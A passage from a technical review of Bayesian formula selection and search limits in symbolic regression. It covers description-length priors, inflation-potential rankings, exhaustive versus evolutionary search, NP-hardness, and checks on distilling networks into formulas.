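The Bayesian information criterion simplifies this further. Each of the N measurements adds a similar amount to I, so ½ ln det I is (p/2) ln N plus a part that doesn't grow with N. Keeping only the terms that grow with N leaves ln Z ≈ ln 𝓛 − (p/2) ln N. Multiplying by −2 gives the usual form,

BIC = −2 ln 𝓛 + p ln N,

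where a lower value is better. In the example above, the criterion charges ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats for the constant instead of 5.1. The missing 2.8 nats depend on the width of the prior and on how informative a single measurement is. With 10,000 measurements the two figures are 4.6 and 7.4, so the gap stays the same. The Laplace approximation itself can fail when several separate values of a constant fit well, as can happen with θ in sin(θx).

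*Bayesian symbolic regression* uses this result to criticise the rule of choosing the formula with the lowest error. Ignoring the penalty is equivalent to keeping it and adopting a function prior that favours each additional constant by a factor of √N. With 100 measurements, every additional constant would make a formula ten times as plausible before any data are seen. Giving all formulas the same prior also favours long formulas as a group. There are exponentially more of them than short ones, so together they would receive almost all the probability.

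The same review compares PySR, at its default settings, with the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that searches for formulas with a high posterior probability. Each data set had between 10 and 1,000 points, generated by adding one of four levels of noise to the constant 31. The Bayesian machine scientist returned a constant every time, while PySR always returned a more complex formula because its score can't select the simplest formula on a front. When the data came from a straight line, both programs succeeded at low noise, but PySR overfitted badly at high noise. Developers of the Bayesian machine scientist ran this comparison, and it covers only these two formulas.

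### Description length as a posterior probability

Description length and the Laplace approximation contain nearly the same terms. Bartlett and colleagues make the match exact by using the prior on the constants to encode them, so that more probable values get shorter codes. Both then contain −ln 𝓛 − ln P(θ̂|f) + ½ ln det I. Description length adds the familiar k ln n for k nodes and n kinds of symbol, Σ ln cⱼ for whole numbers, and (p/2)(1 − ln 3) for rounding the constants. In the Laplace approximation, −ln P(f|D) has −ln P(f) − (p/2) ln 2π instead, apart from an amount shared by all formulas. The two are equal if

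−ln P(f) = k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ + 0.87p.

Desmond leaves out the small last term and writes −ln P(f) = k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ, where k is the number of nodes in the formula, n is the number of kinds of symbol, and the cⱼ are its whole numbers. Ranking by description length is therefore Bayesian model comparison with this particular prior over functions. A formula without whole numbers has a prior probability proportional to n⁻ᵏ, so with four kinds of symbol, each additional node divides that probability by four.

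In the results on the universe's expansion, nearly all of the evidence against the Friedmann equation came from the prior belief that shorter formulas are more plausible. θ₀x² leads the Friedmann equation by 7.12 nats on the chronometers, and θ₀xˣ leads it by 4.91 on the supernovae. Desmond converts these leads into probability ratios of 1,240 and 136. But the structure terms in the earlier table contribute 6.98 nats to the first lead and 5.55 to the second. If the formulas had equal function priors, θ₀x² would be only about 1.1 times as probable as the Friedmann equation on the chronometers, and the Friedmann equation would be about 1.9 times as probable as θ₀xˣ on the supernovae.

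### Vague priors on constants

Computing the evidence also requires a prior for the constants. A search may consider millions of formulas whose constants have no known meaning, so a simple choice is to make every value in a very wide range equally likely. The width of that range strongly affects the comparison between formulas, even though it hardly affects the estimate of a constant, because the data soon narrow the range.

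In the example with y = θ, widening the range from 20 to 2,000 divides the evidence by 100. The surplus constant then lowers the log evidence by 9.7 nats instead of 5.1, although the fit is the same. With an unlimited range, the evidence falls to zero. Using the same range for every constant doesn't solve the problem, because widening it lowers the log evidence three times as much for a formula with three constants as for a formula with one, and not at all for a formula with none. Bartlett and colleagues point out that changing the bounds can change the ranking of the formulas without changing what the data imply about any constant.

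One solution is to let some of the data set the prior. A researcher fits the constants to a training portion, uses the resulting distribution as the prior, and calculates the evidence on the remaining data. The result depends on which points go into the training portion, though. In 1995 Anthony O'Hagan proposed the fractional Bayes factor, which avoids the split by raising the likelihood of all the data to a small power b:

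q = ∫ P(D|f, θ) P(θ|f) dθ / ∫ P(D|f, θ)ᵇ P(θ|f) dθ.

The width of a flat prior appears above and below the line, so it cancels. Under the Laplace approximation,

ln q ≈ (1 − b) ln 𝓛 + (p/2) ln b.

A common choice is b = 1/√N. With 100 measurements, b is 0.1, so the method uses one tenth of the fit to set the prior and penalises each constant by 1.15 nats, half the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. According to Bartlett and colleagues, Bomarito and colleagues used this method to compare formulas, giving every formula the same function prior. Bartlett and colleagues also use it but note a drawback. Because the curvature I also cancels, the method doesn't penalise a constant that needs very fine tuning, whereas description length does.

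### Priors learned from existing formulas

A function prior can also reflect which formulas scientists have used before. The developers of the Bayesian machine scientist collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia's pages on equations named after people. Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, describe the resulting prior as

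−ln P(f) = Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²),

up to a shared amount, where nₒ is the number of times operator o appears in the formula. The developers set the constants α and β so that formulas drawn from the prior, without any data, use each operator about as often as the Wikipedia formulas do, with similar variation from one formula to the next. A common operator such as multiplication therefore costs less than a rare one.

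Because this prior only counts operators, it can't distinguish sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) from sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)). Bartlett and colleagues address this with a Katz back-off model, a technique from language processing that predicts each word from the words just before it. In an expression tree, the model predicts arguments from the operator above them.

Suppose a collection of formulas contains 50 sines, and the argument is a product in 30 of them and another sine in none. The model gives a product as the argument of a sine a probability slightly under 30/50. It divides the small amount held back among combinations missing from the collection by backing off to each operator's overall frequency, so a sine inside a sine has a low but nonzero probability.

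Bartlett and colleagues trained their model on 161 equations, 120 from physics textbooks and lectures and 41 from Wikipedia. They then reranked the formulas for the supernova data, replacing only the k ln n term. The table lists the four best formulas under each prior, with constants taken as positive where a power requires it.

| Structural prior | Nats behind the best | Katz prior | Nats behind the best |
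|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀xˣ | 0 | x(2x + 1/x) / θ₀ | 0 |
| θ₀^(x^θ₁) | 0.78 | (2x² + 1/x) / θ₀ | 1.40 |
| θ₀θ₁^(−x) | 0.83 | (x² + 2x) / θ₀ | 1.63 |
| θ₀x^(x^θ₁) | 0.91 | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 1.72 |

The Katz prior removes xˣ, which rarely appears in science, and moves the Friedmann equation from 37th place to fourth. The equation wasn't in the training collection, so its higher rank isn't due to memorisation.

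The collection also has some unwanted effects on the Katz prior. For the top formula, the prior gives dividing by θ₀ about 1.5 times the probability of multiplying by it, although both versions describe the same functions. The ranking also depends on the rest of the calculation. When Bartlett and colleagues combined the same prior with fractional Bayes factors, θ₀^(1/(θ₁ + 2x)) ranked first, a formula they call somewhat unappealing. They suggest that the model takes too few operators into account at a time, so a strange formula can score well if each of its parts is common.

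They also tested the rankings on five known formulas, adding noise half as large as the spread of the outputs. Description length with the structural prior usually did best. The Katz prior needed fewer data to identify 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a shape that could occur in many sciences. But it often ranked the true formula √x only third, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations. Learning from past formulas seems to help when the true formula resembles them and to hurt otherwise.

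### Priors written by experts

An expert can write down a prior instead of learning it from a collection. Schneider, Totounferoush and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Regular Tree Priors for Scientific Symbolic Reasoning*, use tree grammars, which are rules for growing an expression tree with a probability attached to each choice. One of their examples grows only trees that contain a particular operator at least once. If we take this operator to be the sine, the grammar might produce sin(sin(x)) like this:

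1. It places a sine at the top, with a probability of 1/3.
2. It places another sine below, with a probability of 1/4.
3. It ends the branch with x, with a probability of 1/4.

The formula's prior probability is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/48, while a formula without a sine has a probability of zero.

The main advantage of tree grammars is that they can be combined. An expert looking for a law of gravity might know that the force depends only on the distances between objects, not on where the whole system is, and that the physical units must match. Schneider and colleagues let the expert write a separate grammar for each fact, and a program merges the grammars into one prior. The usual grammars for strings of symbols can't always be combined this way.

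No amount of data can raise a prior probability of zero. Fox and colleagues found that ruling out formulas this strictly also hampers the search. They fitted formulas for how much gas sticks to a surface at a given pressure, with rules such as no gas sticking at zero pressure. Rejecting every formula that broke a rule cut off the intermediate steps between good formulas. Lowering the prior probability of rule-breaking formulas worked better, and in their tests it was also more effective than adding penalties to PySR's search. They warn that even these softer rules can hinder the search if they don't suit the data.

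### The choice of an inflation potential

The function prior matters most when there are few data, as in the study of inflation. Inflation is the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, driven by a field φ. The field's potential V(φ), which is its energy at each value of φ, determines how the expansion went. Theorists have proposed many potentials, but Desmond explains that there are effectively only three numbers to test them with. Two describe the size of the first density variations and how that size changes with scale. The third is an upper limit on gravitational waves from that time.

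Desmond reports an exhaustive search of simple potentials with two operator sets. Set A contains sines, square roots, squares and cubes. Set B has a general power operator instead. With the structural prior, both searches selected

V(φ) = exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))).

This formula behaves well over the range of φ where inflation occurs, but Desmond considers it unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particle physics. It ranks first because its complexity penalty is small. It has six nodes and only three kinds of symbol, which gives a structural penalty of 6 ln 3 = 6.6 nats, and it has no constants. The structural prior adds no extra penalty for nesting three exponentials.

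*Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), the study behind these results, repeats the ranking with a Katz prior trained on *Encyclopaedia Inflationaris*, a catalogue of published potentials. Similarity to these potentials serves as a stand-in for physical motivation. The selected formulas were now

- θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) with operator set A, and
- θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with operator set B.

By the same counting rules, the structures of these formulas take 12.5 and 11.3 nats to describe. The structural prior therefore makes the nested exponential about 380 times as probable as the first formula and 110 times as probable as the second. Three measured numbers that all the formulas can fit are not enough to overturn odds like these.

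The measurements excluded potentials that fit badly, but they were the same throughout, so the choice among these three formulas depended on how people set up the ranking. Penalizing formulas for each node selected the nested exponential. Learning from published potentials instead selected a formula resembling those of earlier theorists, and which one depended on the operator set.

The Katz prior is easier to defend if physicists' past proposals are a good guide to what a workable theory looks like. But the catalogue lists proposals rather than confirmed laws, and most of them must be wrong because they are rival accounts of the same potential. The prior would also put a correct potential of an unfamiliar kind at a disadvantage. The structural prior has the same problem, because penalizing a formula for each node also reflects a belief about nature, with less physics behind it. Publishing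 the winner under several priors, as this study does, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of prior.

The function prior has much less influence when a network answers thousands of queries. At 5,000 queries, the extra term in the inverse-square formula saved 59 nats, ten times the difference between the structural penalties above.

### Reporting several formulas with probabilities

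Posterior probabilities also show how the other formulas compare with the best one. A formula L nats behind the best is e⁻ᴸ times as probable. If the four formulas under the Katz prior in the supernova table were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 62%, 15%, 12% and 11%. For the four under the structural prior, they would be 44%, 20%, 19% and 18%. The true probabilities are lower because many other formulas share the total, so the top formula is far from certain.

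We can estimate how probable a feature is by adding up the probabilities of the formulas that share it. Desmond describes a search for a formula relating the gravity that a galaxy's visible matter should produce to the acceleration astronomers observe. Formulas in which the observed acceleration levels off at a constant, as the gravity of the visible matter becomes very weak, had a combined probability of almost 1. They also had a combined probability of almost 1 on data simulated from a formula that doesn't level off. The true formula can therefore lack a feature whose probability is close to 1, when the data cover a limited range and the function prior favours formulas that behave differently from the true one outside that range.

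An exhaustive search can calculate these probabilities directly for short formulas. For longer ones, a program has to draw a sample in which each formula appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The Bayesian machine scientist does this by repeatedly changing a formula, for example by replacing a node or adding a new operator at the top. It always accepts a change to a more probable formula. If the new formula is only a tenth as probable, it accepts the change about one time in ten, with a correction if the reverse change is easier or harder to propose. Over a long run, the time it spends on each formula is proportional to that formula's probability.

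Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, work with 2,000 formulas at once, which makes the calculation easier to run in parallel. Their program starts with random formulas and gives the data no weight. It then gradually increases that weight, copying formulas that fit the data and dropping those that don't, and alters the copies by mutation and crossover. They give every formula the same prior probability and use fractional Bayes factors for the constants.

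Bomarito and Leser tested the program on 12 physics equations, with 500 data points each and 10% noise. It overfitted on five of them, while similar programs based on ordinary evolutionary search overfitted on almost all. They also compared ways of choosing one formula from the final 2,000. Taking the most frequent formula worked better than taking the one with the highest estimated evidence, and better than using extra validation data. With equal function priors and perfect sampling, the most frequent formula should also have the most evidence. The two choices differed, so the counts must also reflect approximations in the sampling. Bomarito and Leser acknowledge that their random starting formulas are not quite equally likely, and that the program doesn't correct for changes that are easier to make in one direction than the other.

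Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time and to choose their constants. If π is the probability that the network writes a particular formula with particular constants and noise level, R the logarithm of its prior times its likelihood, and Z a number the network also learns, training reduces

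(ln Z + ln π − R)².

When this is zero for every formula, π equals eᴿ/Z, which is the posterior probability. The trained network can then produce as many samples as needed.

Their function prior favours short formulas and common operators. It also rules out some combinations, including an exponential directly inside another, so this program could never return the nested exponential that won the inflation search. In one test, the true formula was ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²), which gives the density of electric charge in a moving object. The program's best formula was ρ₀/cos(v/c). With u = v/c, the two denominators are

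√(1 − u²) = 1 − u²/2 − u⁴/8 − …

cos u = 1 − u²/2 + u⁴/24 − …

At half the speed of light, the denominators of the two formulas are 0.866 and 0.878. Modest noise can hide this difference, and the shorter formula then scores higher because of its prior. Close to the speed of light, the true formula grows without limit while the other stays below 1.9. Boussif and colleagues expect that more data would let the likelihood outweigh the prior.

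They also compared their program with Bomarito and Leser's on seven small formulas, with 20 training points each. Bomarito and Leser's program found the better single formula in six cases. But when each program averaged the predictions of all the formulas it had sampled, a few formulas that went to extreme values outside the training range usually ruined the averages from Bomarito and Leser's program. The newer program's averages stayed finite but were worse than predicting the mean of the test data in five of the seven cases. Sampled probabilities are useful for showing which formulas are still plausible, but these results give little reason to trust their exact values on small datasets.

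### When noise hides the true formula

With enough noise in the data, even a perfect Bayesian calculation can fail to find the true formula. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2023), Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues studied how much noise this takes. *Bayesian symbolic regression* explains their result by comparing only two description lengths, that of the true formula and that of a trivial one, the formula with the highest prior probability.

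A simplified calculation shows why there is a limit. Suppose that the true formula costs C more nats to state than the trivial one, that their outputs differ by Δ² on average when squared, and that the noise has a known standard deviation σ. Over N measurements, the true formula saves about NΔ²/(2σ²) nats on the errors. It has the shorter description only if this exceeds C, so the noise has to stay below

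σ = Δ √(N / (2C)).

With N = 100, Δ = 1 and C = 10, the noise limit is about 2.2. Quadrupling the number of measurements doubles it. The limit depends on the number of measurements and the formulas involved, so no single noise level applies in every case.

Well below the limit, all formulas with similar description lengths resemble the true one. Near it, the Rashomon set contains formulas that describe the same data in quite different ways, and the review suggests that this is usual for real measurements. Above the limit, no other method can reliably do better than the Bayesian one. This claim rests on a proof that the Bayesian method performs best on average when the function prior matches how true formulas arise, so someone with better prior knowledge could still succeed where a general prior fails.

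A network's outputs have no noise, so σ is zero. If the network computed one of the candidate formulas exactly, the limit would disappear, and enough well-placed queries would identify that formula, though they couldn't distinguish it from formulas that are equal to it everywhere. But a trained network usually computes something that no short formula matches exactly. The only formula that generates its outputs is then the network itself, written out with all its weights. If the search can't build that formula, the guarantee that more data lead to the true formula doesn't help.

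Noise in the original measurements still limits whether we can recover the law behind them. Training a network on those measurements and then distilling it is just one way to turn them into a formula, so if they are too noisy for any method to recover the law, this one will fail too, however many times we query the network. The network can help only by adding knowledge that the measurements lack. For example, the particle networks of Cranmer and colleagues have a built-in assumption that forces add. In Bayesian terms, this assumption is a better prior, supplied by the network's designers.

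## How the search limits which formulas can be reported

A selection rule can rank only the formulas that the search has found. A good formula may be missing because the user's settings exclude it or because the search never reached it. Excluding a formula has the same effect as giving it a prior probability of zero, even if the user had no opinion about it.

### Operators, size and nesting

Leaving out an operator makes the formulas for some functions longer and makes other functions impossible to write. Without a tangent operator, tan x has to be written as sin x / cos x. With only arithmetic, a formula can approximate tan x but not reproduce it exactly.

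Each added operator enlarges the search, so including every operator isn't a good solution. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* advises including only the operators you need and avoiding redundant ones, such as a square alongside a general power. But someone distilling an unfamiliar network may not know which ones to include.

When Cox and colleagues fitted formulas to simulated nuclear collisions, they allowed only arithmetic and the second, third and fourth powers. Their formulas for K, which measures how strongly nuclear matter resists compression, were consistently less accurate than neural networks trained on the same data. Some of the networks' outputs had ripples, which a sine or cosine might have described better. Cox and colleagues also suggest that the two measurements they used may contain too little information about K, which could explain why both methods struggled but not why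 the networks were more accurate.

A size limit excludes long formulas and can also make short ones harder to find, because the search may have to try longer formulas before it reaches a short one. The PySR tips therefore recommend a limit of about 35 for someone who wants a formula of complexity 30.

Nesting limits restrict which operators can appear inside others. PySR has none by default, but a preferred setting in the PySR tips forbids sines and cosines inside one another, because searches often produce such nesting. Under that rule, a search could not return sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), even if the network computed exactly that.

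Cox and colleagues limited nested powers to the eighth or lower. One of their selected formulas is (1.038 − 7.047/K − 0.0854/X)⁸, where X describes how readily particles collide inside nuclear matter. It fits very well, with an R² of 0.9993, but its exponent is the highest the search allowed. The exponent 8 may therefore reflect that limit, so it isn't a reliable finding about nuclear physics.

### Penalties during the search

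A penalty makes a formula less likely to survive the search but doesn't forbid it. PySR has an optional penalty proportional to complexity, which is zero by default. PySR's tips suggest setting it to between a fifth and a tenth of the lowest loss you expect. With an expected loss of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.0001 per node, ten extra nodes would count as much as the entire expected loss if the program adds the penalty to the loss.

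If users supply physical units, PySR by default adds a penalty of 1,000 to any formula whose units don't match, which in practice excludes most such formulas.

A preference for short formulas can therefore affect the result twice. During the search, it reduces the number of descendants that long formulas leave, and afterwards the selection rule penalises the long formulas that remain. Applying a different selection rule to the same list changes only the second effect.

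### Hand-made input variables

A user can shorten a formula by supplying a quantity that the search would otherwise have to build. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) uses Newton's law of gravity as its introductory example and treats the distance r between two planets as a measured input. If the inputs were the horizontal and vertical separations Δx and Δy, the search would have to build √(Δx² + Δy²) itself.

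For an inverse-square force, the horizontal part is proportional to Δx / r³. Using only arithmetic and square roots, we can write this in two ways:

- With r as an input, it is Δx / (r × r × r), which has 7 nodes.
- Without r, it is Δx / (s × √s), where s stands for Δx × Δx + Δy × Δy. This has 18 nodes.

Supplying the distance r makes the formula much easier to find, but it also gives the search part of the answer. The search can still leave r out, so finding r in a formula is some evidence that distance matters, though weaker evidence than if the program had built r from the separations.

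The choice of variable also affected Bartlett and colleagues' study of the universe's expansion, which used x = 1 + z instead of the redshift z. With x as the input, θ₀xˣ has five nodes and the Friedmann equation θ₀ + θ₁x³ has seven, if the exponent is a single node. With z as the input, every x becomes z + 1, which adds two nodes. The first formula contains x twice and the second contains it once, so both have nine nodes. θ₀xˣ therefore has fewer nodes only because the study used 1 + z. Cosmologists have good reasons to use that variable, which measures how much the universe has expanded since the light set out.

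Users can also have PySR remove inputs before the search begins. This option, off by default, uses a separate machine-learning method to keep only a chosen number of variables, so no formula can contain the discarded ones.

### Why exhaustive search stops near complexity 10

An exhaustive search can't miss a formula within its operator set and size limit, provided that it tunes the constants correctly. The difficulty is that the number of formulas grows exponentially with their length. Bartlett and colleagues found that the time needed to generate the formulas and remove duplicates grows roughly as

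(1.5k)ᶜ,

where k is the number of symbols, including variables and constants, and c is the maximum complexity. They used eight symbols, so each extra node multiplies the time by about 12. Complexity 10 took 46 minutes on 196 processor cores. At the same rate, complexity 11 would take 9 hours, complexity 12 would take 4.6 days and complexity 13 would take eight weeks. Memory is another obstacle, because the algebra software they used needs a great deal of it beyond about a million functions.

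According to Desmond, a full run at complexity 10, including tuning the constants, takes about 200 processor-hours. He says even far more computing power could raise the limit by only about one node.

Distillation usually involves more symbols, because a network component often has several inputs. The search that produced the inverse-square formula of complexity 18 used 14 symbols. If the growth rule held that far, an exhaustive search of the same space would take about 10 trillion times as long as the 46-minute run.

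Better software can raise the limit slightly. Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, used equality graphs to recognise duplicate formulas. Their program generated all 1,083,803 distinct functions of one variable with up to 12 nodes, compared with 80,407 with up to 10 nodes, in 5 to 10 hours on a single core. Tuning the constants took much longer, about five days on 320 cores for one dataset.

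### Why no program can promise the best formula quickly

Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which makes it unlikely that any program can find the best formula quickly in every case, even one that avoids checking every candidate. NP is a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

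The proof uses a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be this hard. The puzzle is to decide whether you can reach a target by adding whole numbers from a given list, using each as often as you like. For example, the list might be 6, 9 and 20, and the target 44.

1. Create a dataset with a single point, whose inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20 and whose output is 44.
2. Make addition the only operator. Every possible formula is then a sum of inputs, with repeats allowed.
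3. A formula has zero error exactly if its sum is 44. One solution is x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃. If the target were 43, no formula would work.
4. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

Allowing the formula to include a constant doesn't make the problem easier. Virgolin and Pissis add a second data point where all the inputs and the output are zero, which forces the constant to be zero.

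*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) describes this proof as significant but limited, and offers another based on the problem of finding the branching network with the lowest total weight that connects given points.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to distil. The proof by Virgolin and Pissis also covers only the search for the lowest error, without regard to complexity. The exact limit of exhaustive searches, ten nodes, depends on how fast the number of formulas grows and how much computing power is available, so the proof doesn't explain it. Because the problem is NP-hard, a practical search for longer formulas usually returns the best formula it found, with no guarantee that no better one exists.

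### A benchmark with a known answer

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether other programs could find a formula that an exhaustive search could reach. The data were 100,000 noise-free points from the standard normal density, the bell curve e^(−x²/2) / √(2π). Desmond reports results for six programs: the exhaustive search, PySR, Operon, DataModeler, FFX and QLattice.

The exhaustive search found θ₁ × θ₀^(x × x), which has seven nodes, with θ₀ = 0.60653063 and θ₁ = 0.39894231. These constants are almost exactly 1/√e and 1/√(2π), which turn the formula into the normal density. Operon found the same function, but with unnecessary constants that raised its complexity to 11. The other four programs returned only approximations. DataModeler's most accurate formula was about as accurate as the exhaustive search's, but was much longer and had the wrong form.

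No selection rule could have picked the correct formula from PySR's list, because the list didn't contain it. PySR and DataModeler had the same operators as the exhaustive search, so a missing operator wasn't the reason. They also had more computing time, at 240 processor-hours each compared with about 150 for the exhaustive search. Bartlett and colleagues got the same results after half of the 240 hours, so a list that has stopped improving can still lack the best formula.

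The developers of the exhaustive method ran this test. They used mostly default settings for the other programs, and experts in those programs might have gotten better results from them. The test also covers only one function of one variable, which is short enough for an exhaustive search. It doesn't show which program works best on formulas too long for an exhaustive search.

The developers found a similar gap on real data, the chronometer measurements of the universe's expansion. PySR found the true Pareto front up to complexity 6, but from 7 to 10 the exhaustive search found formulas whose log likelihood was up to 2 nats better. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using this comparison as a check. If a program misses the best short formulas on your data, its longer formulas are unlikely to be trustworthy.

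### What a limited running time leaves out

Kronberger and colleagues measured how much of the search space a simple evolutionary program covers. They ran it 50 times at each setting on two datasets, one on flow through rough pipes and one on accelerations in galaxies, and compared the formulas it tried with the complete list of distinct functions.

With 100 formulas in each of 250 generations, a run tries about 25,000 formulas. Even without repeats, that would cover only 2.3% of the functions with up to 12 nodes, and the program kept returning to functions it had already tested in another form. When only short formulas were allowed, it was less likely to find the best one than a random draw from the list of distinct functions.

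The random draw had an advantage because it sampled from a list without duplicates, which someone had to produce beforehand. The evolutionary program was adapted from a small teaching-style program and used a far smaller population than PySR's default. Two developers of the exhaustive method took part in this study.

Evolutionary programs also search the space of formulas unevenly. Kronberger and colleagues describe earlier research in which some tree shapes were much more likely to appear than others. In other experiments, on logical rather than numerical formulas, functions that could be written in more ways were easier to find. An evolutionary search may therefore return a function partly because it can be written in many ways, a property unrelated to the network.

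Longer runs help, but it is hard to know when to stop. The PySR tips describe often letting a final run continue for a week, because a search can appear to settle and then find a new family of formulas. They also describe stopping earlier if the current formulas are satisfactory. Stopping on that basis favors formulas that look right to the user, since an unfamiliar result is more likely to prompt further searching.

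### What repeated runs show

Running a search several times reduces the risk of missing a formula by bad luck. If each run finds it with probability p, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%, the probability of missing it is 7% after 25 runs and 0.5% after 50. For p = 1%, it is still 61% after 50 runs. If the settings exclude the formula, p is zero and repetition doesn't help.

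Results can vary considerably between runs. On one dataset, Cox and colleagues obtained formulas with R² values from 0.80 to 0.99 in five runs, while their neural networks stayed close to 0.97. They chose their published formulas from 25 runs.

Researchers can also count how often a result recurs across searches. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with a small network that combines the probabilities 15 language models give for a yes-or-no question into a single probability. Douven trained the network on 196 questions and ran 50 searches for formulas that reproduced its outputs on those questions. The table shows how many searches used each model's forecasts.

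| Language model | Searches out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 2.5 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B, Phi-4 14B | 50 each |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 |

The eight inputs that appeared in all fifty searches include the four most accurate forecasting models and three of the four least accurate. Douven takes this as evidence that the network uses differences between the models' errors, rather than relying only on the most accurate ones. Fifty searches support this better than one, since a single search might have included the weak models by chance.

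The exact frequencies are less certain. If we treat the runs as independent, a formula that appeared in none of the 50 runs could still have up to about a 6% chance of appearing in each run. The gap between 27 and 23 appearances could easily be due to chance.

The table counts inputs rather than formulas. All 50 searches could have combined the same eight inputs in different ways. On average, a search used 11 of the 15 inputs, but the formula that Douven highlights uses only two:

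σ(p₁ − p₂).

Here p₁ is Gemini Pro's forecast, p₂ is Claude Haiku's, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. One of the 50 searches never used Claude Haiku's forecasts, so this formula can't have appeared in all of them. Most of the recurring inputs must come from longer formulas.

An input can also be missing from the formula even though the network uses it. Another model's forecasts may replace Gemma's, as one measurement replaced the other in the nuclear study. A researcher could check whether the network uses Gemma's forecasts by changing only those forecasts and seeing how much the network's output changes.

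### Why a shared bias also recurs

Recurrence measures how easily a search finds a formula under particular settings, not how well the formula describes the network. If only one run in 50 finds a formula that is more accurate and no more complex than the others, its rarity is not a reason to reject it. Cox and colleagues used recurrence only to break ties that remained after they had applied their other criteria.

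Repeating a search changes only its random choices, so any bias in the settings affects every run. For example, if the operator set has no sine, 50 searches on a network that follows sin x might all return something close to x − x³/6. A function may also recur across runs only because it can be written in many ways.

Douven's 50 searches all used the same network and the same 196 questions, so the frequencies can't show whether another network trained on the same forecasts would rely on the same models. A researcher could test this by retraining the network from different random weights and repeating the searches. Changing the operator set, the input variables or the search program would show whether those choices produced the pattern. If the same eight inputs kept appearing after all these changes, the pattern would be much less likely to result from luck or the settings of a single search.

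## What a mismatch between formula and network shows

Distilled formulas rarely match a network exactly. The search may have missed a better formula, or a preference for simplicity may have ruled out a more accurate one. It is also possible that no short formula describes what the network computes. A few checks help to tell these causes apart:

- Run the same search on outputs from a known formula, at the same inputs. If it fails there too, the search may be at fault.
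- Look at the more complex formulas on the Pareto front. If one of them closes the gap, the preference for simplicity caused it.
- If the search passes its test and longer formulas don't help, the network probably has no short formula in the chosen variables and operators.

### Fidelity and truth

A formula that doesn't match the network's output may still be close to the truth. Suppose the true value is 10 and the network outputs 10.2. Two formulas that give 10.1 and 10.3 have the same fidelity, because both differ from the network's output by 0.1, but the first differs from the true value by 0.1 and the second by 0.3.

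Let y be the true value, f the network's output and g the formula's output. Since g − y = (g − f) + (f − y), squaring and averaging gives

mean (g − y)² = mean (g − f)² + mean (f − y)² + 2 × mean (g − f)(f − y).

The left side is the formula's error against the truth. The right side contains the formula's error against the network, the network's own error against the truth, and a term that is negative if the formula tends to differ from the network in the direction of the truth. The formula predicts better than the network only if this last term is negative and larger in magnitude than the formula's error against the network.

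Researchers have studied the same distinction in knowledge distillation, where a second, usually smaller network learns to imitate the first. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which the true function depends on a factor that the imitated network lacks. They proved that strengthening this factor doesn't change the learning process or the imitation error, but keeps increasing the error against the true function. The same reasoning applies to a formula fitted only to a network's outputs. A simple formula may smooth over the network's irregular errors, but it can't restore a factor that the outputs don't reflect.

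Experiments also show that the closest imitation of a model need not be the most accurate. *Physics-Aware Distillation of a Grid Foundation Model for Real-Time Edge Inference* (2026) compares several ways of training a small network to imitate a large model of a power grid. In predicting how much power generators should supply, the small network that matched the large model most closely was not the most accurate. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. On some jets, a small network trained independently did better than a large one, and training it to imitate the large one made it more likely to repeat the large one's mistakes. Overall, though, imitation removed many more mistakes than it added.

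A mismatch can remain even when an exact copy is possible. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), networks learned to imitate others of the same design, but their agreement never reached 100%.

### Formulas for the Lorenz system

Tan and colleagues tested distillation on the Lorenz system, whose three quantities change at the rates

u′ = 10(v − u), v′ = u(28 − w) − v, w′ = uv − 2.7w.

The researchers mixed the three quantities into ten simulated measurements and trained a model to predict how fast each measurement changes. A linear encoder reduces the measurements to three numbers, a small network predicts how those numbers change, and a linear decoder converts the result back. They then used PySR to replace the small network with three formulas, limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, with a maximum complexity of 35.

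The data came from a single simulation of 160,000 steps, with the first half for training and the second for testing. The table shows the mean squared errors against the true rates of change.

| Middle part of the model | Training half | Test half | Test error as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.22 | 8.18 | 0.09% |
| Formulas | 15.52 | 15.65 | 0.18% |
| Formulas, with the encoder and decoder readjusted | 12.51 | 12.66 | 0.15% |

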